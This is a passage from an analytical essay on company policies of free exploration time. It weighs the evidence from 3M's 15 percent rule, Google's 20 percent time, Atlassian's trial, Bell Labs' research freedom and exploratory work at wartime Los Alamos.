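In his management principles, commonly dated to 1948, McKnight told managers to delegate, to let good people do their jobs in their own way, and to tolerate mistakes, because destructive criticism kills initiative. (3M's history dates his point about delegation to 1944.) The lines 3M quotes from the principles don't include any number of hours. McKnight also intervened in research. One Saturday he listed the company's new products by date and noticed that nothing profitable had appeared for six years. That afternoon he created a department to study the commercial value of every research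 project and recommend which ones to stop.

A photo caption in the same history describes 15 percent time as the equivalent of two daily coffee breaks plus lunch. That is about right, since 15 percent of an eight-hour day is 72 minutes. But if inventors actually worked on their own projects during their breaks, 3M lost no time on assigned work, just as it lost none when people used their Saturdays.

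### The Post-it Note, step by step

The Post-it Note is 3M's best-known example, and 15 percent time played a part in it. The national launch came twelve years after the adhesive was invented, and most of the steps in between depended on something other than 15 percent time. The dates below come mainly from *Post-it Notes*, an entry in MNopedia, the Minnesota Historical Society's encyclopedia.

| Date | What happened | Where the time or money came from |
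|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Spencer Silver, trying to make a strong adhesive, makes a weak one that peels off cleanly | Silver's assigned research |
| 1968–1973 | Silver looks for somebody at 3M who can use it | Silver's persistence |
| 1973 | Art Fry thinks of a bookmark that won't fall out of his hymnal | A church service |
| Mid-1970s | Fry works on coating and manufacturing | 15 percent time, plus time and money that his boss helped him find |
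| Mid-1970s | Henry Courtney and Roger Merrill get the adhesive to stay on the note | Work by other members of the research team |
| 1977 | 3M tests the product in several cities, with poor results | Company money |
| 1978 | 3M gives away samples in Boise, Idaho | Money from the top of the company, outside the usual approval process |
| 1980 | National launch | Company money |

Silver said his discovery was not a free-time project. The Miami Herald's *History of 3M & its stock* quotes him as saying, "It was part of my job as a researcher to develop new adhesives." Fry thought of a sticky bookmark during a sermon in 1973, or 1974 by some accounts. He realized he had invented a note when he started using the bookmarks to write messages to his boss.

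Fry next had to stop the adhesive from rubbing off on other surfaces, and 3M had no equipment that could coat paper precisely enough. He used his 15 percent time to look for solutions, so he could start without first persuading anyone that sticky paper was needed. But his boss, Bob Molenda, encouraged him and helped him find more time and money, so Fry might well have got permission anyway.

3M then tested the product in shops in four cities, and consumers were lukewarm. Joe Ramey, a new division vice president, went to one of the cities with Fry's technical director, Geoff Nicholson, and found that advertisements and brochures didn't get the idea across; people needed to try the notes. Free samples were expensive for a product that had just failed, so Ramey skipped the normal channels and asked Lew Lehr, who was running 3M, to pay for them. In Boise, about 90 percent of the people who tried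 the notes said they would buy them.

Years earlier, Ray Hunder had experimented in Drew's Pro-Fab Lab with a memo pad that had adhesive along the edge, but the idea alone was not enough. Unlike Fry, he apparently lacked a suitable adhesive, a manufacturing process and a vice president willing to argue for a second market test.

3M's other examples are similarly mixed. 3M's British careers page credits 15 percent time with multilayer optical film, a highly reflective plastic used in screens. According to the company's history, though, the film began in a central research laboratory looking for a cheap backing for tape. Two researchers from different divisions met at an internal science fair, and their team then won two Genesis Grants, which 3M awards to projects that can't yet get a regular budget. Several divisions also helped fund the work.

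The engineer Len Volin used his 15 percent time to invent a machine that slits adhesive tape as the factory makes it, so nobody has to store giant rolls and cut them later. Volin estimated that each of the seven machines in use saved the company $1 million a year. He built the first working prototype in the hallway of his half-finished house, with his own vacuum cleaner, because his department had little laboratory space.

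### The Six Sigma years

In December 2000, 3M hired James McNerney of General Electric as its first chief executive from outside the company. McNerney extended Six Sigma, a set of statistical methods for removing variation and defects from a process, to all of 3M, including its laboratories. Hindo (2007) reported in the BusinessWeek article *At 3M, A Struggle Between Efficiency And Creativity* that a couple of months into a project, researchers had to fill in a "red book" with scores of pages on possible uses, market size and manufacturing problems.

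3M had prided itself on getting at least a third of its sales from products launched in the previous five years, but by 2007 the share had fallen to a quarter. Fry blamed Six Sigma. He told Hindo that finding one successful business takes 5,000 to 6,000 raw ideas, and that anyone using a system built to eliminate waste would ask why the company couldn't just come up with the right one first. Another veteran, Michael Mucci, recalled that after one meeting the technical staff agreed that the new process would never produce anything like the Post-it Note. Mucci had since lost his job and accused 3M of age discrimination, so he was not a neutral witness. But 3M's vice president for research admitted that people in the laboratories had invented Six Sigma projects to fill a quota.

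Six Sigma was only one of the changes under McNerney. He also cut about 8,000 jobs, or 11 percent of the workforce. He held research spending at just over $1 billion a year from 2001 to 2005 and cut capital spending from $980 million to $677 million in two years. Any of these could have reduced the number of new products. If a product can take twelve years to reach the market, some of the shortage in 2007 was also probably due to weak research in the 1990s. Feyder (2001) reported in *3M to use favorite GE quality program* that parts of 3M were already using Six Sigma before McNerney arrived.

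Sales of new products at 3M may not have fallen. Hindo's figures imply total sales of about $16 billion in 2001, and they approached $23 billion in 2006. If new products still made up a third of sales in 2001, they brought in about $5.4 billion that year and about $5.7 billion in 2006. On those numbers, their share dropped because sales of older products grew by about 60 percent. That is still a worrying sign for a company that depends on inventions, but it is a different problem from a collapse in creativity.

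The best evidence in Hindo's article comes from other companies. Mary Benner and Michael Tushman studied 20 years of patents from paint and photography firms and found that patents building mainly on earlier work made up a much larger share after the firms adopted quality programs. This fits March's argument that organizations drift toward refining what they already know. But the study is evidence about heavy process control, not free time.

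Any project that outgrew 15 percent time seems to have faced a much stricter review under McNerney, but Hindo doesn't report that McNerney abolished 15 percent time itself. McNerney's successor, George Buckley, exempted research scientists from Six Sigma targets. Buckley also raised the research budget by 20 percent in the same period, so a recovery under him would have been as hard to explain as the decline.

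### 3M in 2025 and 2026

According to 3M's website as of July 2026, employees may still spend 15 percent of their time on projects they choose "in support of our business objectives." The Canadian article describes looser terms, with "no expectations and no questions asked," so an employee who reads both may not know which terms apply.

New products' share of sales has fallen much further than it did under McNerney. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M still has reshaping to do, but don't expect a 'big bang'* (2025) puts it at about 10 percent. De Lombaerde reported in IndustryWeek in 2024 that product launches had dropped from more than 1,000 a year to about 150 over roughly a decade. According to Manufacturing Dive, 3M executives attribute the decline to supply-chain trouble, the pandemic, the phaseout of PFAS ("forever chemicals"), and heavy investment in a health care business that has since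 become a separate company.

Product launches then recovered. 3M introduced 284 products in 2025, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, and is aiming for 1,000 by the end of 2027, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Bill Brown, the chief executive since 2024, moved staff and money into product development and promised stricter business cases, which is nearly the opposite of telling people to follow their curiosity. Many of the launches are small improvements, such as a new version of painter's tape, so the count is a poor guide to whether 3M will soon produce something comparable to the Post-it Note.

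3M has continued to advertise the 15 percent rule while new products have fallen from a third of its sales to a quarter and then to a tenth. The rule was evidently not enough on its own to prevent that decline.

### Google's rules and Mayer's estimate

Google's version formally gave engineers more freedom. Henderson (2017), in *Software Engineering at Google*, explains that they could spend up to 20 percent of their time on any project, without approval from a manager or anyone else. The result still had to pass legal, privacy, security and business reviews before launch.

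Henderson, who had been an engineer at Google for more than ten years, gives four reasons for the policy. It gives people time to build a demonstration of an idea whose point others wouldn't immediately see. It keeps them motivated and stops them from burning out on tedious tasks. Seeing colleagues work on experimental projects encourages others to try them. Finally, engineers at any company will start unofficial projects, and if these are allowed, people can mention them in their regular status updates instead of hiding them. Henderson also concedes that it is extremely difficult to give objective evidence that any one of Google's engineering practices improved its results.

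Marissa Mayer, then a Google vice president, said in a talk at Stanford that she had reviewed Google's launches from the second half of 2005 and found that 50 percent had been built in 20 percent time (Mayer, 2006, *License to Pursue Dreams*). She reasoned that because half the launches came from a fifth of the time, 20 percent time had produced two and a half times the output one would expect.

That follows only if engineers spent exactly a fifth of their hours on these projects and nobody worked on them as part of an assigned job. Neither is likely. Mayer told the same audience that people rarely set aside every Friday. They might take a few weeks off from their main project, or work on their own idea in the evenings and on weekends. A promising project would also have needed help from people whose job was to get products ready for release. If free time covered only the prototype, those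 launches used far more than a fifth of Google's hours, and the advantage could disappear. Mayer's count also gives a minor feature the same weight as a major product.

Unless Mayer was very generous in assigning credit, the 50 percent figure still means that a lot of engineers were using the time in 2005 and that Google was willing to release what they made. Mayer doubted that the number of hours was the important part. She thought engineers took the policy as a sign that the company trusted them.

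### Gmail, AdSense and Google News

Gmail appears on almost every list of 20 percent projects because Google described it as one. In the April 2004 press release announcing Gmail, reprinted by Business Insider, Google said that a user had complained about her email and that a Google engineer thought fixing it might make a good "20 percent time" project. Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, denies that it began this way. He told McCracken (2014), in *How Gmail Happened*, that "it was an official charge" from the very beginning. Google has continued to call it Buchheit's "side project."

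AdSense, which places advertisements on other people's websites, is harder to classify. Google's founders credited it to 20 percent time in their 2004 letter to investors, but Paul Buchheit developed the first prototype as part of his work on Gmail, according to the chapter "Paul Buchheit" in a book of interviews with company founders. A separate team under Susan Wojcicki then built the product, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. Buchheit does see a connection with the policy. "I think I may have something to do with 20 percent projects," he said in an interview quoted in *The 20% Doctrine*, because he had "created a few things on the side." He seems to mean that he works on things that catch his eye, which sounds more like a habit than a use of reserved hours. As with Drew, his example may help explain why the rule exists more than it illustrates the rule.

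Krishna Bharat, the creator of Google News, had helped start Google's research group and had built a personalized online newspaper as a graduate student in 1993. The attacks of September 11, 2001 left him stranded at a conference in New Orleans, trying to follow the news from many websites at once. About six weeks later he had a prototype that gathered stories from 150 sources and grouped articles on the same event. In his Riptide interview, *Krishna Bharat*, he describes sending it around the company, winning over Mayer and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and launching it in September 2002 with 4,500 sources. He does not mention 20 percent time in his account of the prototype.

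In *How Google Works*, Schmidt and his colleague Jonathan Rosenberg count Google News as a 20 percent project. They and Bharat may both be right. Nobody assigned Bharat the project, but a research scientist who works on search has a loosely defined job, and improving the search for news was arguably part of it. A 20 percent rule adds little for someone who already has that much freedom.

The public transit directions in Google Maps are a much clearer case. Avichal Garg started the project in his 20 percent time while he was a product manager on the team that fights spam websites, according to Matt Cutts, the Google manager quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Matt Cutts Defends Google's 20% Time* (2013). Transit directions are unrelated to fighting spam, so it is hard to see how Garg would have worked on them without some kind of permission to spend time away from his regular work.

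### Permission without time

In August 2013 the news site Quartz declared the policy effectively dead in *Google's "20% time," which brought you Gmail and AdSense*. Its main source, an anonymous former employee, said that engineers now needed approval and that senior management discouraged managers from giving it. Google measured managers by their teams' productivity, and the targets assumed everyone spent all their time on assigned work. Under the slogan "more wood behind fewer arrows," Larry Page, who had become chief executive in 2011, had also closed Google Labs, where the company showed off experiments.

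Google replied that 20 percent time was still part of its culture. Cutts called it "great" and said the projects usually led to launches or new skills. Other engineers insisted they had never needed permission, and one dismissed a critic who had spent only six months at the company. Four years later, Henderson described the formal rule the same way.

Quartz's *Google engineers insist 20% time is not dead* quotes an engineer who had used the time consistently for seven years. The engineer confirms that nobody needed permission but agrees that the policy was "as good as dead" because performance reviews seldom rewarded side projects. The engineer calls taking the time "a losing move" and says people needed 40 percent, half to do the work and half to tell everyone about it.

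Employees joked about "120 percent time" because their own projects came on top of a full job. Schmidt and Rosenberg use nearly the same phrase but don't seem to see it as a complaint. They write that the program is about freedom rather than time. They say the work often happens on nights and weekends, and nobody can stop it as long as the regular job gets done. They add that people can save up the time and that one product manager took a whole summer.

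Google gives engineers who work on their own ideas at night some support, including the use of its computers and software and the right to talk openly about what they are doing. But the arrangement favors people with free evenings and gives an overworked engineer no relief. It also fits Manso's model badly, because engineers lose sleep to projects that fail and may get no reward for those that succeed.

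In 2016 Google started an internal incubator called Area 120, named after 20 percent time. Employees applied with an idea, and those who were accepted left their regular jobs to work on it full-time. They no longer had to fit a project into an already full week, but a committee chose which projects went ahead. Google canceled about half of the projects in September 2022. Most of the remaining staff lost their jobs in the company-wide layoffs of January 2023, and Google kept only three projects to absorb into other divisions. A central incubator is easier to close than a right that every engineer holds, because it has its own budget and staff. But a company can also leave such a right in place and make it unattractive, as the seven-year veteran found.

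### Atlassian's trial

The Australian software company Atlassian gave its engineers 20 percent time for six months in 2008 and put the cost at about $1 million. The company then checked how much of the time people had used, and it was closer to "1.1 percent time," according to the Wikipedia copy on Knowledge (XXG). Developers said their biggest problem was fitting in the free day while under pressure to deliver new features and fix bugs.

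If the $1 million assumed that everyone would take the full day, the hours people actually took cost only about $55,000. The trial therefore doesn't show whether 20 percent time is worth the money, since hardly anyone took it. It does support March's prediction that assigned work will crowd out exploration. Atlassian had announced the free time and accepted its cost, but evidently hadn't reduced anyone's assigned work to make time for it. Assigned work may also have crowded out exploration at 3M and Google without anyone measuring it.

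A free day each week may also be especially easy to lose, because people can always find a reason to postpone it. The evidence on university breaks somewhat supports longer blocks that several people take at the same time.

### Why lists of successes give no success rate

Neither 3M nor Google has published the number of free-time projects that people started and abandoned, so we can't calculate a success rate from their successful products. Ten successes would be a 10 percent rate if staff had tried 100 projects, but 0.1 percent if they had tried 10,000. The closest thing to a rate comes from the seven-year veteran at Google, who guessed that 20 to 40 percent of their own projects had produced "real" results. That is one enthusiast's estimate, and the engineer didn't define "real."

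Free time could be a good investment even if few of the projects succeed. By 2013 AdSense accounted for about a quarter of Google's annual revenue of more than $50 billion, and one product of that size could pay for a great many failed projects. But the case for the policy then depends almost entirely on whether AdSense needed it, and Buchheit's account gives some reason to doubt that it did.

A company can't measure the effect of free time without knowing what the same people would otherwise have done with those hours. Google's exceptionally able engineers and 3M's inventive chemists also produced valuable things on assigned work, including Gmail and Silver's adhesive. A company could learn more by giving free time to randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of the other teams, but neither 3M nor Google appears to have done this.

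Companies' accounts of where their products came from are also unreliable. Once a product succeeds, people look for its origin, and an origin in free time makes a better story for job applicants and investors than a manager's instruction. That is presumably how masking tape and Gmail got onto lists of free-time products. Nobody looks for the origin of a product that failed. The opposite error also occurs, because a manager who likes a side project may make it official within weeks, and people may later remember it as assigned. The two errors probably don't cancel out.

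Mayer started with Google's launches and traced them back to their origins. Starting with the 20 percent projects and following them forward would have taken longer, but it would have shown how many came to nothing. Google may once have had the information to do this. If engineers mentioned their projects in their status updates, as Henderson describes, the company had a rough record of what they had started.

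## How much freedom Bell Labs gave its scientists

Bell Labs had no rule reserving 15 or 20 percent of scientists' time for their own projects. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly, set up the laboratory in 1925. Its researchers produced the transistor, information theory and the Unix operating system, and people who want to repeat that success disagree about what to copy.

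One explanation is that managers found gifted people and left them alone. Mervin Kelly took over research in 1936 and later became president. 1517's *why bell labs worked*, a 2025 essay by an employee of a venture capital fund, describes him as more of a patron than an employer. He and other managers reportedly gave people problems and checked on them a few years later. When two physicists first demonstrated the transistor in December 1947, nobody invited Kelly, who didn't know what they had been doing.

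Gilliam argues in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* that freedom worked because researchers knew the telephone system's problems and somebody was waiting for the answers. Gilliam calls this a "long leash, but a narrow fence." Basic researchers could look around for a while before choosing a project, but the project was supposed to matter to the telephone business. They couldn't refuse engineers' requests for help, and these requests gave them ideas. About a tenth of the staff were systems engineers, who tracked new research and the network's faults and looked for ways to match the two.

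Gilliam relies heavily on John Pierce, who worked at Bell Labs from 1936 to 1971. Pierce was first told to do research on vacuum tubes, which amplified telephone and radio signals before the transistor, but nobody said which tubes or why. He called this "close to cruel and unusual punishment" and learned what was needed by talking to colleagues. Pierce estimated that for every researcher who needs more freedom, ten need more guidance.

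These explanations overlap. Even in 1517's version, managers often supply the problem, and Pierce's managers did leave him alone. 1517 and Gilliam disagree about what has to accompany freedom. 1517 puts most weight on a manager's taste in people, and Gilliam on contact with people who have problems to solve. Both have something to promote. 1517 has a program that gives people $100,000 to explore, and Gilliam wants research organizations to hire systems engineers.

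### Davisson's electron waves

In 1927 the physicist Clinton Davisson showed by experiment that electrons can behave as waves, work that won him a Nobel Prize ten years later. In the memoir *Clinton Joseph Davisson*, Kelly (1962) writes that Davisson stayed in industry after the First World War because the company had assured him of freedom to do basic research. According to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, no policy gave him that freedom, and he had to persuade management to let him study electron waves.

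Gehrenbeck's history, *Electron diffraction* (1978), partly supports both. Harold Arnold, the head of research, first assigned Davisson to test the parts of vacuum tubes that emit electrons. Davisson's next assignment was to study the electrons that come off a tube's other metal parts when a beam hits them. This was a practical problem, since stray electrons made tubes unreliable. Davisson and an assistant, Charles Kunsman, noticed that about 1 percent of the electrons in the beam bounced back with almost no loss of energy. Davisson hoped to use these electrons to explore the inside of the atom, and convinced his superiors to let the two of them spend a large part of their time on it, with help from the workshop.

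The results were poor for two years. By the end of 1923 Kunsman had left and Davisson had given up, but he tried again a year later with Lester Germer. In February 1925 they found that a tube had cracked and the nickel target inside had oxidized. They cleaned the nickel by heating it for a long time, which happened to rearrange it into a few larger crystals. The electrons then scattered in a new pattern. Davisson and Germer spent a year preparing a target made of a single crystal, but the results were disappointing again. In the summer of 1926, during a vacation with his wife, Davisson attended a meeting in Oxford and heard the physicist Max Born cite his old data as evidence that electrons were waves, which gave him a theory to test when he got home.

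Davisson therefore had about six years, with one interruption, to pursue a question that had no obvious use to a telephone company. A manager who demanded good results after three years would have ended the project. This supports the case for patience, but it is an example of patience with one man, and Kelly describes the place that Arnold made for him as very rare in industry at the time. Most of the scientists who had arrived around the same time as Davisson moved into management.

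The company's interest in tubes also mattered. Gehrenbeck notes that physicists at Göttingen and Cambridge had abandoned similar experiments because they had trouble producing a good enough vacuum and detecting such weak beams. Davisson had an advantage that university freedom had not given them, because he worked where vacuum tubes were the main business.

Retellings have also simplified the project's origin. An account in Physics Today (1964) traced the discovery to a patent suit over vacuum tubes. Gehrenbeck checked the documents and found that the suit concerned evidence from before Davisson and Germer arrived, so any connection was very indirect.

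### Jansky's radio static

Bell Labs assigned Karl Jansky to find the sources of static that interfered with transatlantic telephone calls, which then went by radio. In 1932 he found that some of it came from interstellar space, a discovery that founded radio astronomy. Invention & Technology reports that management barred him from researching the subject further because it lay outside the laboratory's domain.

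Jansky's supervisor, Harald Friis, disputed that version in *Science* in 1965, writing that Jansky had been free to continue and had never asked to. But in a 1934 letter home, Jansky had complained that Friis had moved him from the interstellar waves to general work on measuring noise. Both men could have been sincere, because a supervisor can stop a project without forbidding it by continually assigning other work, as engineers at Google later found.

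From AT&T's point of view, Jansky had finished the job. Engineers could not stop the radio noise coming from the galaxy, and knowing more about it would not have made calls clearer. Gilliam's narrow limits on Jansky's research kept him on useful work, but astronomy lost several years of research by the person best placed to do it. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the laboratory was supposed to serve the telephone system or science.

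The policy that Jansky encountered in the 1930s is a poor guide to what Bell Labs allowed thirty years later. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, working at another Bell Labs site, discovered the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

### The transistor

Kelly wanted to replace the mechanical switches in telephone exchanges, which were expensive to maintain. He thought the replacement might come from semiconductors, materials that conduct electricity only under certain conditions. About ten years before the transistor was invented, he told the physicist William Shockley that they needed something solid that could amplify and switch, according to *Potential factors in Bell Labs' intellectual progress, Pt. 1*, a set of forum notes on a history of the laboratory.

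In 1938 Kelly put Shockley in a small group whose members could choose their own problems, but only within the semiconductor field. Two years later he warned his superiors not to expect immediate results. In 1945 he reorganized the physics department around solid materials instead of vacuum tubes, with theorists, experimenters and chemists on the same teams.

Shockley tried to build an amplifier by using an electric field to control the current through a sliver of semiconductor, but it didn't work. According to *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010), in 1946 Shockley asked a new colleague, John Bardeen, to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped on the surface were keeping the field out. Managers then encouraged Bardeen and the experimenter Walter Brattain to do basic research on these electrons. More than a year later, in November 1947,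 a chance discovery in that research enabled them to make the first transistor.

Kelly could easily have directed the program without knowing what Bardeen and Brattain were doing that month. He had chosen the field, hired many of the people and said years in advance what device he wanted. 1517's own essay describes news reaching him layer by layer, a week or two at a time, so there were managers in between who knew more. Bardeen and Brattain were free to choose their method, and were allowed to stop building amplifiers and study why the last one had failed. A manager in a hurry might have told them to try another design.

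The transistor also depended on directed research. During the Second World War, researchers at Bell Labs and elsewhere learned to purify silicon and germanium for radar. Pierce said that without those advances there would have been no chance of making a transistor.

After the first transistor worked, Kelly gave the job of refining it to another manager and left Shockley free to look for something new. Shockley came up with the junction transistor, a sturdier design that became the standard. Aghion and colleagues' model also supports early freedom followed by later management, but Kelly applied that sequence to the transistor project and not to Shockley, who stayed in research.

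### Shannon's special favor

Before information theory made him famous, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns, on cryptography and on carrying calls more efficiently, and he often advised engineers. Information theory, which he founded, deals with how much information a channel can carry and how to send it reliably. This is close to the central problem of a telephone company. Shannon is the usual example of a genius at play, remembered for riding a unicycle down the corridors and building machines that played chess, but Gilliam points out that most of these stories date from after he became famous.

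Bell Labs seems to have rewarded Shannon with the freedom to do whatever he liked, and Gilliam thinks he achieved very little with it compared with his earlier work. When Shannon left for MIT in 1956, he wrote to his supervisor that this freedom had always seemed "something of a special favor."

Shannon developed information theory before he had unlimited freedom, so it's hard to credit that freedom for the theory. But his less impressive work afterward doesn't show that freedom made him less productive. Almost anyone who founds a science in their early thirties will do less impressive work later, just as professors who got tenure partly for their hits tended to have fewer hits afterward.

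### Hamming's Friday afternoons

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who shared an office with Shannon for a time, said in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research* that he set aside the time from Friday lunch onward for "great thoughts." He would then discuss only large questions, such as what part computers would play at AT&T and how they would change science. If he did this every week, it took up about 10 percent of his working time.

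Hamming used Fridays to decide what was worth doing, not to run separate projects. He noticed, for example, that scientists did about nine in ten experiments in the laboratory and the rest on computers, and predicted that the proportions would reverse. He then pushed Bell Labs toward computing during the rest of the week.

This takes much less time than a side project. Half a day is too short for most experiments but long enough to ask whether the current one matters. It also lets a scientist explore which problem to work on, a choice where a mistake may waste years. But Hamming could act on his conclusions because he had considerable control over his other four and a half days. He said that great scientists keep 10 or 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a way to attack one. Someone with a full list of assigned tasks could see the same opportunity and be unable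 to pursue it.

Hamming's own account is the only evidence that spending Fridays on large questions worked. He was a successful scientist explaining his success, and we don't know how many colleagues did the same with no results.

As at 3M and Google, permission to explore at Bell Labs didn't always come with working hours for it, and others there used their evenings. Gilliam recounts that the engineer Joel Engel, bored with his assigned work on a beeper, spent his spare time helping two colleagues plan the first cellular telephone system. Kelly used to tell new employees that they were paid for seven and a half hours a day but earned raises and promotions by what they did in the other sixteen and a half.

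### How wide the fence was

Douglas Osheroff, who won a Nobel Prize for work on very cold helium, recalled in an interview being allowed to research "whatever we wanted" in his part of Bell Labs (Corneliussen, 2013, *Is legendary Bell Labs the US's "gold standard for innovation"?*). A. Michael Noll, who did research at Bell Labs in the 1960s, instead describes "apparent freedom" in *Memories* (2015) and says that management knew how to make it seem complete.

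According to Noll, Bell Labs hired scientists whose dissertations and interests already matched its own. Scientists chosen this way can do what they want and still do what the company wants. In 1954, Business Week similarly called the freedom partly illusory because the laboratory had picked people who would fit. Osheroff's memory and Noll's can therefore both be accurate, and asking researchers whether they felt free won't reveal how much freedom the organization gave them.

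Bell Labs also checked on its researchers regularly. Every year department heads ranked their researchers against one another, and the ranking affected salaries. People who produced no results were transferred or reassigned. Noll recalls managers ending whole lines of research, including one on pigeons and intelligence, after years without significant progress. Pierce, by then a senior manager, once burst into Noll's office to see some results for himself, bypassing two levels of management. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers checked in every few years, or with Gilliam's description of bosses as mentors. Noll says they were real bosses, who understood the work because they had done it themselves.

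Bell Labs sometimes gave its scientists more freedom in choosing subjects than Gilliam suggests, though. Béla Julesz did admired research on depth perception, which Noll thinks had little or no direct relevance to telephones. Someone at AT&T objected to research on computer music and art, but Pierce and William Baker, the vice president for research, defended it. Scientists needed only a department head's support to start a project, without a long proposal or outside review.

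The company was less tolerant of research that threatened its business. In the 1970s, when the government was suing to break up AT&T, Noll made a rough calculation suggesting that households were subsidizing businesses' telephone service. Bell Labs told him to leave, and he transferred to the parent company.

### What made the freedom affordable

Only a small minority of Bell Labs staff had this freedom. Noll puts the research area at about 6 percent of staff, which in 1965 would have been roughly 850 people out of more than 14,000. Almost everyone else developed specific equipment. Research cost about 0.3 percent of the telephone system's revenue, or a ninth of AT&T's total spending on research and development.

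AT&T could also expect to be running the network when a result became useful. Its work on lasers and optical systems began in the 1950s and led to fiber-optic lines across the country in the 1980s. Even a small improvement was valuable because it applied to millions of telephones. One executive liked to say that replacing lead cable coverings with plastic had saved more than the laboratory's entire research budget for the decade in which chemists developed the plastic covering. In the break-even formula from the theory section, the time left to use a discovery and the number of users were both very large, so even an unlikely idea could be worth testing.

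Kelly hired well partly because few others were hiring. The historian William Manchester, quoted in Invention & Technology, said that American industry had only four research openings for physicists in 1937. Around that time Kelly recruited Shockley, Pierce and Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his part in inventing the laser. After the war he had to compete with universities, and later with start-ups that could make a scientist rich.

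Most people who joined Bell Labs stayed for their whole careers, so managers could judge a researcher over many years. Research directors often placed new scientists, including Shockley, with Davisson for their first year or so. New scientists needed time to learn which problems mattered, and long careers made the wait worthwhile for the company.

Bell Labs had a separate development staff, so its researchers could keep doing research. Kelly believed that scientists who followed their inventions even into early development would lose touch with their field, and that many would stop being productive. During the Second World War, when nearly all the research staff turned to development, Davisson did not. He gave the basic problems of radar tubes what Kelly calls "unhurried consideration," and the engineers could consult him. Separating research from development works only if engineers want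 the results. Fairchild Semiconductor had trouble moving research from its laboratory into production, according to Riordan. When Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left to found Intel, they deliberately did not set up a separate research laboratory.

### One Bell Labs

Osheroff says that the money for basic research disappeared after the government broke up the telephone monopoly in 1984. Noll studied the figures for the National Science Foundation a few years later and found that research and development as a whole had fared well in funding and staff. Both can be true if companies moved money toward products with quicker returns. In 1990 Bell Labs reorganized to serve the company's near-term needs, and Robert Dynes, a physicist who left for a university, said that relevance to the business had become the important yardstick.

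Within a few years, the breakup of AT&T took away Bell Labs' secure income, long horizon and guaranteed customer, as well as its mission of improving a national telephone service. Pierce thought that the mission was the essential thing and that AT&T had not replaced it. Because scientists lost freedom at the same time as these other losses, the laboratory's decline can't show how much their freedom had contributed.

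Comparisons with other laboratories are no easier to interpret. Riordan writes that many companies founded central research laboratories in the 1950s and 1960s in imitation of Bell Labs, and these declined too. 1517 argues that Google, Microsoft and Apple have never produced another Bell Labs, despite having more money than AT&T had when it founded the laboratory, because they won't give people radical freedom. But they also lacked a telephone monopoly, a supply of unemployed physicists and a field in which quantum mechanics had just opened up new possibilities. In the 1930s, before Kelly's reforms had much effect, General Electric and DuPont were doing research as impressive as Bell Labs' under different management.

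Even a comparison within Bell Labs would have a selection effect, because Kelly gave extra freedom to the people he thought had the most insight. His group of 1938 had more freedom than other physicists in the building, and one member later shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor.

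## Open research inside laboratories with an urgent mission

The US government set up the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico in 1943 to build an atomic bomb. AT&T could wait decades for useful results from its research, but Los Alamos had about two years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider Manhattan Project, had promised the Army a weapon by August 1, 1945. The laboratory still let some of its physicists work on ideas outside the main plan. One of these ideas became essential, and another did nothing for the war effort.

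### Neddermeyer's implosion group

Physicists called the main plan the gun design. In April 1943, in introductory lectures for new staff, Robert Serber mentioned alternatives that nobody had analyzed carefully, including one called implosion. According to *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'*, Caltech physicist Seth Neddermeyer took to the idea at once and proposed exploring it. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, agreed to a small program. Neddermeyer ran it as one group within the ordnance division, with experiments at Los Alamos and at an explosives laboratory in Pennsylvania.

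Deke Parsons, who headed the division, gave implosion a low priority. According to the Department of Energy's history of the project, the gun design seemed simple and practical, and was closer to familiar artillery. Interest in implosion grew in the autumn of 1943, when mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that it was more promising than the laboratory's leaders had thought. Oppenheimer brought in George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, and in June 1944 asked him to take over all the implosion work. Neddermeyer became a senior technical adviser, which the Nuclear Museum describes as a demotion.

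By July, measurements had shown that plutonium made in a reactor would not work in a gun design. The laboratory could still build a gun bomb with uranium, but the government had spent heavily on producing plutonium, and implosion was now the only way to use it. *The Manhattan Project* describes how Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory that month. Robert Bacher took over a division to experiment with implosion and design a bomb, Kistiakowsky led another to develop the explosives, and Parsons moved to overall construction and delivery. AIP's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* dates the new structure from August. Implosion research, which had begun with a single group, now had two divisions, and the laboratory tested an implosion bomb on July 16, 1945.

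The early start probably saved time, because by the summer of 1944 the laboratory already had experienced people, test sites and a list of known problems. It's hard to say how much, because the new leaders replaced much of Neddermeyer's approach and somebody else might have taken up the idea. Groves's deadline also didn't depend on implosion, since by late 1944 field tests had eased most doubts about the uranium gun.

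### A backup is different from free exploration

An organization funds a backup because its main plan for reaching a fixed goal might fail. In free exploration, the researcher also chooses the goal, or at least doesn't have to say which goal the work serves.

A manager can estimate the rough value of a backup. Suppose the main plan has an 80 percent chance of success and an independent backup has a 30 percent chance. The backup raises the chance that at least one works by 6 points, to 86 percent. If the main plan proves impossible, the backup adds 30 points instead. Implosion became more valuable as a backup in roughly this way in July 1944. A manager can't make the same estimate for free exploration, because no one has defined success in advance.

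Neddermeyer's work was mostly a backup. It served the laboratory's assigned goal, Oppenheimer, the director, had approved it, and Neddermeyer's job was to lead it. But Neddermeyer had only just arrived when he proposed it, and the head of ordnance preferred something else. The term "protected exploration time" therefore fits the short period before Oppenheimer's approval better than the year after it. The case supports letting staff propose backups, but it is much weaker evidence on whether to leave a fifth of everyone's week unassigned.

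It is also a single case, and it is famous only because the plutonium gun failed. Few people remember the other alternatives in Serber's lectures.

Edward Teller's work was closer to free exploration. Since before Los Alamos opened, he had wanted to build a fusion weapon, which would be far more powerful than the bomb the laboratory was working on. In 1944 Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, needed Teller's group for the implosion calculations. Teller preferred to work on fusion, and Oppenheimer eventually released him from the implosion work and gave it to Rudolf Peierls, a physicist from the British team. Teller kept a small group, which later moved into a division under Enrico Fermi.

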